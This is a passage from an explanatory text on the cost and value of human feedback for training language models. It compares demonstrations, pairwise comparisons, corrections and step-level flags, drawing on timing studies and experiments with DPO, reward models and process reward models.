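Asking for one comparison per passage saves only limited time over a demonstration, because the labeler still has to read the passage, which takes more than half of her four minutes. Showing her three summaries of the same passage and asking about all three pairs saves more, because the reading time is divided among three comparisons. The measured time was 1.8 minutes per comparison, a little over a quarter of the time for a demonstration. This is even lower than dividing the reading time predicts, probably because she has already read all three summaries by the time she reaches the last pair.

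The saving has a small cost in information, because the three answers overlap and together carry at most 2.58 bits instead of three.

Wu and colleagues briefly tried the same trick with demonstrations, asking for several summaries of one passage at different lengths. The summaries came out too similar to be worth collecting. Shared reading therefore favors comparisons, and it matters more as the material gets longer. If a labeler needs *R* minutes to read the passage and makes *k* comparisons on it, the time for a demonstration divided by the time for a comparison is

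$$\frac{R + 4}{R/k + 1.5}$$

With a 2.5-minute passage and one comparison, the ratio is 1.6. With a 30-minute document it falls to 1.08, so a lone comparison costs nearly as much as a demonstration. Three comparisons on that document bring the ratio back up to almost 3. (These figures assume that writing and comparing take no longer for a long document, which is generous, and a labeler needed over 12 hours just to read a whole book.)

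### The results by label and by hour

For the training experiment, Wu and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family. They trained three versions on demonstrations alone, using about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then collected about 5,000 comparisons of the first version's summaries and about 10,000 of the second's, fitted a reward model and ran one round of reinforcement learning for each. The hours below are the number of labels multiplied by 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 minutes for a comparison.

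| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Labeling hours | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,083 | About the same as 5,000 of each |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 692 | About the same as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 | 0 | 2,167 | Clearly worse than 10,000 of each |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,383 | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

A developer who already has 5,000 demonstrations can get the same improvement from 5,000 more demonstrations, which take 542 hours, as from 5,000 comparisons, which take 150 hours. Comparisons therefore give more improvement per hour, though not per label. A developer who already has 10,000 demonstrations gets more improvement from 10,000 comparisons (300 hours) than from another 10,000 demonstrations (1,083 hours), so comparisons are then better per label as well as per hour.

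The experiment doesn't show when comparisons first become the better use of an hour, because every version had at least 5,000 demonstrations. It also doesn't show the best split between the two, because the number of comparisons always matched the number of demonstrations. For example, it didn't test 5,000 demonstrations with 20,000 comparisons, which would have taken about 1,140 hours, less time than 10,000 of each.

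### Why comparisons won with fewer bits

Counting bits would have predicted the opposite result. A set of three comparisons takes 5.4 minutes and carries at most 2.58 bits, or less than 29 bits an hour. Wu and colleagues note that a single demonstration may carry thousands of bits.

Part of the explanation is that most of those bits concern wording, and supervised fine-tuning gives every word equal weight. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, it also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. The model still learns a great deal from the first few thousand demonstrations, such as how long a summary should be and what to include. Later ones mostly repeat those lessons. Comparing two summaries the model has just written gives information about whatever still varies in its output, including the mistakes it still makes.

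Training on demonstrations also limits quality, since a model that copies people perfectly is only as good as they are. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, and about 21,500 comparisons of answers written by models. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. Some of that gain came from making 64 attempts, which takes more computing power every time someone asks a question. When a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model made a single attempt per question, people preferred its answers to the demonstration-only model's only 58% of the time.

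Training with a reward model also gets more out of each comparison, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to score new outputs adds no human judgment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using a controlled experiment on Reddit summaries. They trained one model directly on human comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For another, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both runs used the same starting model and training settings. The second model wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4o, though it had no additional human data.

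Swamy and colleagues attribute this to what they call a generation-verification gap. On many tasks, the rule for recognizing a good output is simpler than the rule for producing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among behaviors that some simple rule would rate highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the summarizer's size. In another test, nearly tripling the number of posts used for new summaries made almost no difference, which counts against the rival explanation that extra samples simply make the optimization easier. The researchers present the gap as the hypothesis that held up best in their tests.

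If they are right, comparisons should lose much of this advantage on tasks such as the museum problem, where checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the training method. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found in tests with a small language model that fitting a separate reward model took fewer comparisons than DPO to learn people's preferences. DPO can need fewer when the reward model cannot represent those preferences but the main model can represent the right behavior. The two large studies of budget splits rely mainly on DPO, so they may understate how much a model can learn from a small number of comparisons.

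### More than a thousand training runs

The OpenAI experiment compared a handful of models on one task. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models more than 1,000 times on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and comparisons made up the rest. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

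Demonstrations alone did best with fewer than about 1,000 examples. Above that, results improved as the share of comparisons grew, and the researchers recommend about three comparisons for every demonstration. A bad split could waste most of a large budget. On summarization, helpfulness and math, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. A second method of preference fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to DPO. On math, however, even the best split did only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

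The crossover at around 1,000 examples is much earlier than in the OpenAI experiment, where demonstrations and comparisons were still about equally useful per label at 5,000. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure why, but one likely reason is the quality of the demonstrations. Trained labelers wrote them for OpenAI, while the later study used summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves, so its models had less to learn from extra demonstrations. Its base models were also newer and probably needed fewer examples to learn what a summary should look like. A developer can't assume that either threshold will hold for a new model and task.

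### The cold-start problem

Although comparisons do so well at larger budgets, skipping demonstrations altogether usually works badly, and not only in math. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Without any demonstrations, the smaller models improved little on any task, while larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions.

In one of their examples, a shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. The heels cost $33 and $66, and together they cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $104. The pretrained model answered $200 without showing any working. After 1,000 demonstrations, it set out its steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and got $94. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it started numbering its steps but repeated the same useless line without reaching an answer. After 1,000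 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it correctly answered $104.

The researchers read 50 responses from each model and found the same pattern more widely. Training on comparisons alone led the model to attempt several steps, but it didn't learn the required format. Its answers also got longer without getting much better, averaging 568 characters against 457 in the training solutions. When the model trained on the 1,000 demonstrations first, its answers averaged 446 characters.

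The formula for DPO helps explain this. For a question *x* with a chosen answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy of its starting point, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The setting λ, usually written β in DPO papers, controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the frozen copy. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that this constraint is the main obstacle. The pretrained model often answers math questions in a word or a phrase, so writing out every step is a large departure. Training on a few demonstrations first moves the starting point closer to step-by-step answers, so DPO then has to change the model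 much less.

The formula also implies a second obstacle. Suppose both answers in a pair begin with "Step 1: add up the passengers". Making that opening more likely raises both terms in the brackets by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. The comparison can therefore directly teach the model only which continuation is better, whereas a demonstration also trains the opening. This probably mattered in the math experiment, because the answers in each pair came from a model that had already seen 1,000 demonstrations, and many would have shared a format that the pretrained model rarely used. When the researchers reduced λ to allow more movement, math scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the distance from the starting point wasn't the only problem.

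A small number of demonstrations is enough to fix the problem. The researchers allocated 10%, 1% or none of a 10,000-example budget to demonstrations. Even the small shares helped, much more in math than in instruction following, where the pretrained model was already closer to the right style.

Nakano and colleagues had faced a more extreme case with their web browser. A pretrained model couldn't issue commands in the browser's format, so it had to be trained on demonstrations before it could produce answers for people to compare.

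Raghavendra and colleagues mention that some reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning from a cold start, without demonstrations. But they also see similarities between their own results and problems others had with such methods. It seems safest for a developer who will train on a fixed set of comparisons to start by checking whether the model ever produces the right sort of output, and to buy demonstrations first if it doesn't.

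### How prices change the split

All of these splits count examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then relaxed this assumption for math and instruction following. Their synthetic math data, which GPT-4o wrote and scored, cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, or about two to one. For human data, they compared an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per written example with the $0.67 that another group paid per comparison. They describe this ratio as between one to one and two to one, but the figures give 0.75 to 1.5.

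The simulations ranged from cases where a demonstration cost ten times as much as a comparison to cases where a comparison cost five times as much as a demonstration. Under most of these cost ratios, the best plan was still to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

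A split counted in examples can look very different in hours. At OpenAI's timings, one demonstration takes 6.5 minutes and the recommended three comparisons per demonstration take 5.4 minutes in total, so demonstrations are 25% of the examples but 55% of the labeling time. A developer who instead gave demonstrations 25% of the hours would end up with nearly 11 comparisons per demonstration. That might be a good choice, since comparisons are quick to collect, but it isn't the split the study tested.

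### The near-optimal region

Wang and colleagues argue that looking for the single best split is the wrong goal, because several splits often perform about equally well and small disturbances can change which comes first. They look for all the splits that come close. If *P*(*r*) is the model's performance when demonstrations get a fraction *r* of the budget, the near-optimal region for a tolerance ε is

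$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \left\{\, r \in [0,1] : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, \max_{r'} P(r') \,\right\}$$

Suppose a model scores 58, 74, 76, 72 and 65 when demonstrations get 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the budget (these scores are invented). With a tolerance of 10%, any split that scores at least 68.4 counts as near-optimal. The near-optimal region then runs from 25% to 75%, a width of 50 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold rises to 72.2, which excludes the 75% split and reduces the width to 25 points.

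Wang and colleagues ran this analysis on the same four tasks as the earlier study, with three families of models and budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. The share of possible splits that came within 10% of the best result, 55 to 75%, is an average over several budgets. A finer grid of nine splits gave similar results on math and summarization. They left smaller budgets out of the main analysis because the ranking of splits changed from one budget to the next. The broad plateau has therefore been shown only for developers who can afford several thousand labels. The researchers agree that the best choice moves toward demonstrations alone at around 1,000 examples.

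The plateau's width also depends on how much of the budget each kind of feedback uses. It generally widened as the researchers raised the price of a demonstration from two to five to ten times that of a comparison. But they also tried a budget of computing time, in which a demonstration used half as much as a comparison. On math with Llama models, the plateau then shrank to a single split for the smallest model, even with a tolerance of 10%. For the model with eight billion parameters, it was only 25 points wide. The plateau could also narrow under a budget of human time if outputs are slow to read but quick to write, though nobody has tested that.

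### Testing the split on a small model

Wang and colleagues measured how many of the splits that were near-optimal for a small model stayed near-optimal for a larger one in the same family. The near-optimal range usually carried over, which is useful to developers, but the exact best split did not do so reliably.

They turned this into a procedure. Train the smallest model in the family with each of the five splits, find the near-optimal region for a tolerance of 5 to 10%, and use its midpoint for the large model. Across their existing runs, this choice was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance. Simply dividing the budget equally was much less reliable at the stricter tolerance:

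| Task and model family | Small-model test, 5% | Equal split, 5% | Small-model test, 10% | Equal split, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The procedure is expensive when people provide the labels, because it tests all five splits at the full budget, including one with only demonstrations and one with only comparisons. For a budget of 10,000 examples, the developer would need 10,000 of each before deciding how to divide the budget. The researchers estimate that the computing for the five small runs costs about $2. They assume that human labels cost $0.50 to $1.00 each, so the 20,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $20,000, twice the budget. The method saves computing time, which was already cheap, and is most useful to someone who already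 has a large dataset or can generate labels with a model.

### Does the region widen with scale?

Wang and colleagues also report that larger models generally have wider near-optimal regions, which would mean that the split matters less as models grow. This is partly because they define tolerance as a percentage of the best score. Suppose two splits score 20 and 16 on a small model, and 80 and 76 on a large one. With a tolerance of 10%, a split must score at least 18 on the small model and 72 on the large one to count as near-optimal, so the worse split qualifies only on the large model. The large model therefore has the wider region, even though the splits differ by four points on both models.

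The researchers checked this by fixing the tolerance in points, based on the smallest model's score. For Qwen models, the region still mostly widened with scale. For Llama models, it widened and then narrowed on instruction following. On math it narrowed with scale, and only one split qualified for the eight-billion-parameter model. Regions still carried over between models in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Llama on math, the exact best split carried over unusually well. The evidence for testing splits on a small model is therefore stronger than the evidence that the region widens with scale.

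A wide region of near-optimal splits can also mean that training achieved little. On helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 after. When no split changes the model's score much, nearly all splits are near-optimal.

### How far these results reach

Neither of the two large studies paid anyone to write demonstrations. GPT-4o wrote the math solutions, and the instruction-following data were also machine-generated. For helpfulness, the demonstrations were the highest-rated existing responses, and for summarization they were the Reddit posters' own summaries. Wang and colleagues largely reused the earlier study's datasets, so their results are not a fully independent check on it. Both studies avoided comparing human demonstrations with synthetic comparisons, or the reverse, but this doesn't ensure that the demonstrations were as good as a trained labeler's. If careful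 demonstrations teach a model more than these did, both studies overstate the relative value of comparisons.

Results from synthetic labels may not hold for human ones either. Banerjee and colleagues found that performance changed differently with budget for the two kinds of preference data. On helpfulness, synthetic pairs produced most of their gain within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance leveled off. Models trained on human pairs stayed close to their starting performance until the budget reached $13,000, when two of the three overtook the best synthetic result. Price doesn't fully explain the difference. On summarization, Llama 3.1 8B won 59% of the time with 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, but 72% with synthetic pairs, which cost about $200 per 10,000.

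Human comparisons also vary a great deal. Banerjee and colleagues tested a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it left all three models worse at giving helpful answers than before. Reddit scores reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. For reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while carefully selected pairs brought steady gains. A developer can't look up a general figure for how much additional comparisons help, because that depends on who made them, how, and on which outputs.

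A study's scoring method can also hide differences. Wang and colleagues graded summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that people preferred summaries optimized for a reward model to those optimized for ROUGE. Two splits that score equally well on ROUGE-L might therefore differ in quality to a reader. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge summaries and helpful answers, which is closer to measuring what people care about but doesn't replace human judgment.

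Only the OpenAI experiment combined trained labelers, both kinds of feedback and measured times. It is also the oldest of the three and covers only one model size and one task. The later studies are much broader, but they count examples or assume prices instead of measuring times. A developer could cheaply get much of the missing information by timing a few labelers on 50 items of each kind before committing the budget.

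People can demonstrate every task in these studies, including writing a short summary, answering a question and solving a grade-school math problem, and so can the models that wrote many of the labels. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what to do when nobody can write a good example. Comparisons would look more attractive in that case, because demonstrations would be expensive or wrong. But the cold-start problem would remain, and its usual solution is a few hundred or a thousand good demonstrations, which the developer would struggle to buy.

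## Corrections

A developer who can't afford to have people write good examples can ask them to repair the model's own attempts instead. The model still gets a finished output to imitate, and the person only has to write the parts the model got wrong. Whether this saves money depends on how much of each attempt is worth keeping.

### When repair is cheaper than writing

The demonstrator and the corrector both have to read the question, so that time cancels out. The demonstrator then spends a time *W* writing. The corrector spends *R* reading the draft, *F* finding what is wrong with it and *M* mending it. The correction is cheaper when

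$$R + F + M < W$$

Suppose she has to redo a share *s* of the draft, and redoing a line takes *k* times as long as writing it afresh. Then *M* = *ksW*, and the condition becomes

$$s < \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{R+F}{W}\right)$$

In the museum problem, suppose the draft takes 40 seconds to read, the fault takes 20 seconds to find and each line takes 15 seconds to write (invented numbers again). A demonstration takes 150 seconds. Redoing lines six to ten takes 75 seconds, so the correction takes 135 seconds and saves only 15. With *k* = 1, a correction breaks even when she has to redo 60% of the lines. If the model had gone wrong in line two, she would have had to redo nine lines, and the correction would have taken 195 seconds.

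It helps to remove hopeless drafts beforehand, because an editor recognizes one only after spending a minute on it. In *HelpSteer3*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on chatbot responses and then paid other people to edit them. They excluded responses that most reviewers had rated "not helpful", which would have needed complete rewriting, and those rated "perfectly helpful".

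As the model improves, *s* shrinks and the price of a correction falls, while the price of a demonstration stays the same. But the price of a correction can't fall below *R* + *F*, because even a perfect museum answer takes a minute to check. Finding faults can also get slower as they become rarer. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes a study in which people corrected the outlines of objects in photographs over three rounds. Deciding that an outline needed no correction took about four seconds. The average time per round rose from 10.8 to 11.9 seconds, probably because the remaining errors were smaller.

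A correction costs more when the repair needs an idea the person lacks. A corrector may see that one line of a proof doesn't follow from the line above without knowing how to bridge the gap. A demonstrator can choose a method she knows, but a corrector has to make the model's method work or abandon it. If redoing a line takes three times as long as writing it afresh, the break-even point in the museum example drops from 60% of the lines to 20%. A corrector who can't find the idea can still mark the bad line and leave the revision to a model.

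### Nine rounds of medieval Latin

Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, recorded how the effort of correcting a model's labels fell over a whole project. The project labeled each word's grammar and linked it to the word it depends on in 160 inventories of goods, compiled in Marseille between 1258 and 1446 in Latin mixed with Occitan. In each round, a model labeled about 200 new sentences, Pizzorno corrected them, and a new model trained on all the corrected sentences so far.

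Punctuation marks count as words in the table. "Links changed" is the share of words for which Pizzorno changed the link or its label. The last column shows how the model that produced each round's drafts did on a separate test set, measured as the share of words it tagged entirely correctly.

| Round | Minutes per sentence | Seconds per word | Links changed | Drafting model's tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
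| 1 | 2.57 | 15.9 | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 11.4 | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 9.8 | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 22.2% | 58.9% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 14.1% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 17.8% | 67.6% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 15.6% | 83.1% |
| 8 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 17.8% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 18.0% | 90.4% |

The whole project took 33 hours. The share of words that the model linked and labeled correctly rose from 48% to 92%. Time per sentence fell to a fifth of its starting value, partly because the first batch had more long sentences. Time per word fell to about a quarter.

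Both the model and the annotator improved over these months. From round five onward, the share of changed links stayed between 14% and 18% while the time kept falling. That alone doesn't prove that practice made the annotator faster, because the share excludes corrections to tags, and the tagging was still improving.

Comparing neighboring rounds is a better way to separate the model's effect from the labeler's practice. The drafts for rounds five and six came from models with almost the same tagging accuracy, and Pizzorno changed more links in round six, yet the time per word fell by 13%. Between rounds seven and eight the model again barely changed, and the time fell by 15%. Those two steps account for more than half of the fall in seconds per word after round five. Between rounds six and seven, when tagging accuracy jumped by 15 points, the time per word didn't fall at all. Each round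 is only 200 sentences corrected by one person, and some batches may have been easier, so this is a rough estimate. But it suggests that some of the speedup came from practice, so a developer who credits all of it to the model will underestimate how long a new labeler takes.

Pizzorno judged that correcting even the poor first drafts was faster than annotating from scratch, but timed only the corrections. The inventories were unusually repetitive, with ten grammatical patterns covering 44% of the sentences. Pizzorno expects the correction rate to level off earlier and higher on more varied writing, which would include most of what people ask chatbots to write.

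### Editing a machine translation

According to *Time Is Effort* (2025), studies by Guerberof, by Plitt and Masselot, and by Green and colleagues, published between 2009 and 2013, showed that editing a machine translation can make translators more productive than translating from scratch, and can also improve the final text. Translation is a favorable case for corrections because the editor knows both languages, so she usually knows how to fix an error, and she can check the translation against the source text.

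The same field treats technical effort (edits and keystrokes), time spent and mental work as separate. Counting edits is easy but can mislead. In the Latin project, Pizzorno changed about the same share of links in rounds six and nine, but round nine took 37% less time per word.

### Taking over from a robot

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks and taking over when they chose to. People were in control for about 40,000 of about 200,000 time steps.

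Other studies differ on whether this share falls with training. In *I3L* (2026), three operators corrected a robot that was learning to hang up mugs, with 25 attempts in each of three rounds. The cumulative share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These are running averages that include the first round, so the share in the later rounds must have been lower than the final figures. In a user study for *MILE* (2025), by contrast, people intervened 30 to 40% of the time throughout.

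Someone has to watch the robot to know when to step in, so a one-minute attempt takes a minute of her time whether she steers for 20 seconds or for five. If a demonstration also takes a minute, the correction saves no time, and any advantage has to come from covering the situations in which the robot fails. Reducing the share of time she spends steering saves money only once it lets one person supervise several robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that their training method needed about 30% less human effort than others, by which they mean less intervention, not fewer hours of supervision.

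The time a demonstration takes also depends on the equipment. In *HAND Me the Data* (2025), two people demonstrated a robot's path either by steering it with a virtual-reality controller or by moving their own hand along the path. Using their hands was more than three times as fast. A correction that takes half as long as a demonstration with the controller would therefore take longer than a demonstration by hand.

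### Speed claims without matched timings

Many of the published claims about fast corrections come from image segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to an object such as a tumor or a plant root. Sporring reviewed how these studies measured human effort. Few studies run a fair test, which would have similar people correct a model's output and label from scratch on similar images, count the time for the whole session, and compare the resulting models.

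The photograph study mentioned above is known for its comparison of 34 seconds to correct an outline with 108 seconds to draw one from scratch. Its researchers measured the first number but estimated the second from the speed of an older project, adjusted for the number of corners in each outline. Different people therefore did the two jobs under different conditions.

In another study, a physician outlined 933 hearts in CT scans with help from a model that learned from the physician's corrections during the work. The last ten hearts took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand. But the early hearts took longer with the model than without it, and the figure for the last ten doesn't include that extra time. The timing also excluded pauses of 20 seconds or more, which may have left out some of the time spent looking for errors.

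A third project, XpertLoop, found time savings of up to 90% for kidneys and 48% for tumors. One radiologist did each timed task, correcting drafts from an already optimized model on some scans and outlining others by hand. The estimated saving per tumor examination was $5.63, with a 95% interval from a loss of $7.26 to a saving of $26.09.

Corrections can also look good when they are compared with a weak alternative. In a study of surgical videos, each video took 6.34 minutes by hand, 3.56 minutes by correcting the output of a model that was retrained along the way, and 1.60 minutes with an existing general-purpose segmentation tool.

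In a test of RootPainter, a program for training segmentation models on images of plants, two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's output and labeling images in full. The models trained on corrections did slightly better on new images (the measurements they produced had an *R*² of 0.80, against 0.75), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The annotators always did the corrections first, so the order could also have affected the result.

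Even accurate timings are a poor guide to what the model learns. Five people outlined cell clusters in microscope images with two tools, each at 0.7 seconds per object. The first tool produced less accurate outlines, scoring 0.72 against 0.76, yet the model trained with it scored higher on new images, 0.51 against 0.42. Five annotators are too few to establish that the first tool is better for training, but the result shows why a developer should test the trained model as well as the corrected data.

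### What the learner gets

A correction provides a better output, a preference for the new version over the old one, and some evidence about where the fault was. Learning from each of these requires a different training method.

If the developer uses the corrected museum answer as a demonstration, the model trains on all ten lines, including the five it already got right. When an editor changes only a few words of a long response, nearly all of the training text is the model's own. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in a model they trained to edit responses according to written feedback. After supervised fine-tuning on human edits, the model left about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. They suspect the model had learned to copy the original as a shortcut, since copying gets most of the words right.

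Comparing the corrected answer with the original avoids some of this waste. The two versions of the museum answer share their first five lines, which cancel out in DPO, so training focuses on the lines that differ. Wang and colleagues built pairs in which a good edit beat an unchanged copy or a bad edit, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning. After this training, the copying stopped, but overall quality changed little, from 86.4 to 87.0 on a set of difficult prompts, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

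A correction shows only roughly where the fault is. The edit to the museum answer changes five lines, although only one contains a mistake. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising robots didn't react to single bad moves but took over after progress had stalled for a while, so the harmful move may have come well before the takeover.

A learner can also infer too much from a correction. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) simulated robots that had to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. When a person corrects an action, the robot treats every action except the one she shows as unacceptable in that situation. If there are two safe ways around the vase and she shows one, the robot wrongly rules out the other. If every option does some damage, she picks the least harmful one, and the robot records it as acceptable.

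### What people leave unchanged

An editor who stops as soon as the output is acceptable hasn't shown what she would have liked best. How much she changes depends on her training and instructions. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made few changes to machine translations, averaging 8.0 on a measure of the edits between draft and final text. Experts in language technology scored more than ten points higher. The researchers suggest that translators tend to follow professional guidelines for this kind of editing. A learner that treats untouched text as approved can therefore learn different things from the same draft, depending on who corrected it.

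The draft can also anchor the editor, pulling her toward its wording or method. Several professionals surveyed for *QE4PE* (2025) said that machine translation was good for productivity and repetitive work but made the result less creative. These opinions don't measure anchoring, but they point to a real difference between corrections and demonstrations. Someone who starts with a blank page might organize the whole answer differently, and no edit to the draft will reveal that.

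Robots have the opposite problem, because the human's method can conflict with the learner's. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their fully trained robots often preferred different actions from the ones people had shown them, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right, though both approaches could succeed. The corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations. The researchers therefore used takeovers mainly as hints about what to try, which worked better in their tests than methods that mainly imitated the takeovers.

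Untouched text may also contain mistakes that the editor missed. Sporring gives a formula for the simple case in which people mark only real errors:

$$P(\text{marked}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{marked} \mid \text{error})$$

If editors change 8% of the words in a draft, it may have had errors in 8% of its words, all of them caught, or in 16%, half of them caught. The editing record would look the same in both cases. Sporring recommends having someone independently check a random sample of the unmarked text.

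The Latin project shows why such a check would be useful. On the test sentences, the model that drafted round five got about 30% of the links or their labels wrong, but Pizzorno changed only 14% in that round. The model that drafted round nine got about 8% wrong, and Pizzorno changed 18%. Pizzorno may have missed errors in the earlier, worse drafts. But Pizzorno labeled phrases that recurred across rounds the same way more than 99% of the time, though these phrases were short and easy. Another possible explanation is that the batches differed from the test sentences.

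### Editors who ignored the feedback

HelpSteer3 had reviewers write feedback on each response and separate editors revise the response using up to three of these reviews. The published data include edits of 14,461 responses. Editing lengthened programming answers by 782 characters on average, probably because editors added comments and handled unusual cases. In the other categories, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

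Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed instead. Wang and colleagues examined samples of these disagreements and found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to do the rewriting, whereas a reviewer can raise one without extra work. Deleting a weak passage is also quicker than improving it, and the bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same responses lengthened them by 33.

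The project had to have bad edits redone, which meant paying for two edits of the same response. It recovered some value by using 3,274 responses with both a bad and a good edit as comparison data. Some accepted edits still left points in the feedback unaddressed. Each editor had written a short summary of the changes, so the researchers had a language model check the summary against each review and dropped the reviews that the summary didn't address. This check is cheap, but it relies on the editor's description of the work, so a developer would still need to compare some edits with the original responses.

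## Flags on single steps and passages

If the labeler in the museum example clicks on line six and stops, the developer saves the 75 seconds she would have spent redoing the last five lines but gets no repaired answer for the model to imitate. Her click labels the first five lines good and the sixth bad. Whether these labels are worth buying depends on what a model can learn from them and whether another model could produce them for less money.

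### Training a process reward model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model learns only whether the final answer was right. Given the question and the first *t* steps, the process reward model estimates the probability *r*ₜ that step *t* is correct. If a labeler flags step *j* as the first wrong one, training adjusts the model to maximize

$$\log(1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t$$

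For a solution with no errors, the first term disappears and the sum covers every step. Training uses nothing after line six of the museum answer.

It makes sense to ignore the steps after the first error because what counts as a "correct" step can become ambiguous there, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. A labeler who stops at the error on line six saves time and doesn't have to decide whether lines seven to ten count as wrong.

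To choose between whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied them. A ten-step solution with 0.98 on every step scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.1, the solution scores 0.08. A 20-step solution with 0.98 on every step scores 0.67, so multiplying slightly penalizes length. Using the lowest step score instead gave nearly the same results. The developer can then have a model write many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

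### The price of a step label

Checking a final answer against a known one takes the same time however long the solution is, and a program can do it almost for free. Labeling steps takes more time as solutions get longer. If a line takes *t* seconds to check, a flag on line *j* takes *jt* seconds, and a clean solution of *T* lines takes *Tt* seconds. At six seconds a line, the museum flag takes 36 seconds and a clean ten-line solution takes 60, while checking the final answer by comparing $15.85 with $16.53 takes about two.

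*HaPRL* (2026) gives measured times for a related choice. For a model that answers questions by searching an image, one annotator recorded which regions she inspected and what she found there. This took about 1.5 minutes a question, or 27.6 hours for 1,104 questions. Marking only the region that contained the final evidence took about ten seconds a question, a ninth of the time.

The difference in cost largely disappears when nobody knows the right answer. As Lightman and colleagues point out, a person then has to look for the first mistake just to decide whether the solution is correct. Once she has found it, flagging it takes one more click. Step labels therefore look most expensive on school mathematics, where researchers have mostly studied them, and should look much cheaper on tasks whose results nobody can check quickly.

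Quality control raises the cost of step labels. Lightman and colleagues paid for about 1.09 million but trained on about 800,000. They excluded about a quarter because those labels had been used to test the labelers or came from tasks a labeler couldn't complete.

### Two early experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of label on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entry test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.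 The researchers treated every step from the first major mistake onward as wrong and every earlier step as correct, which gave them 9,856 step labels.

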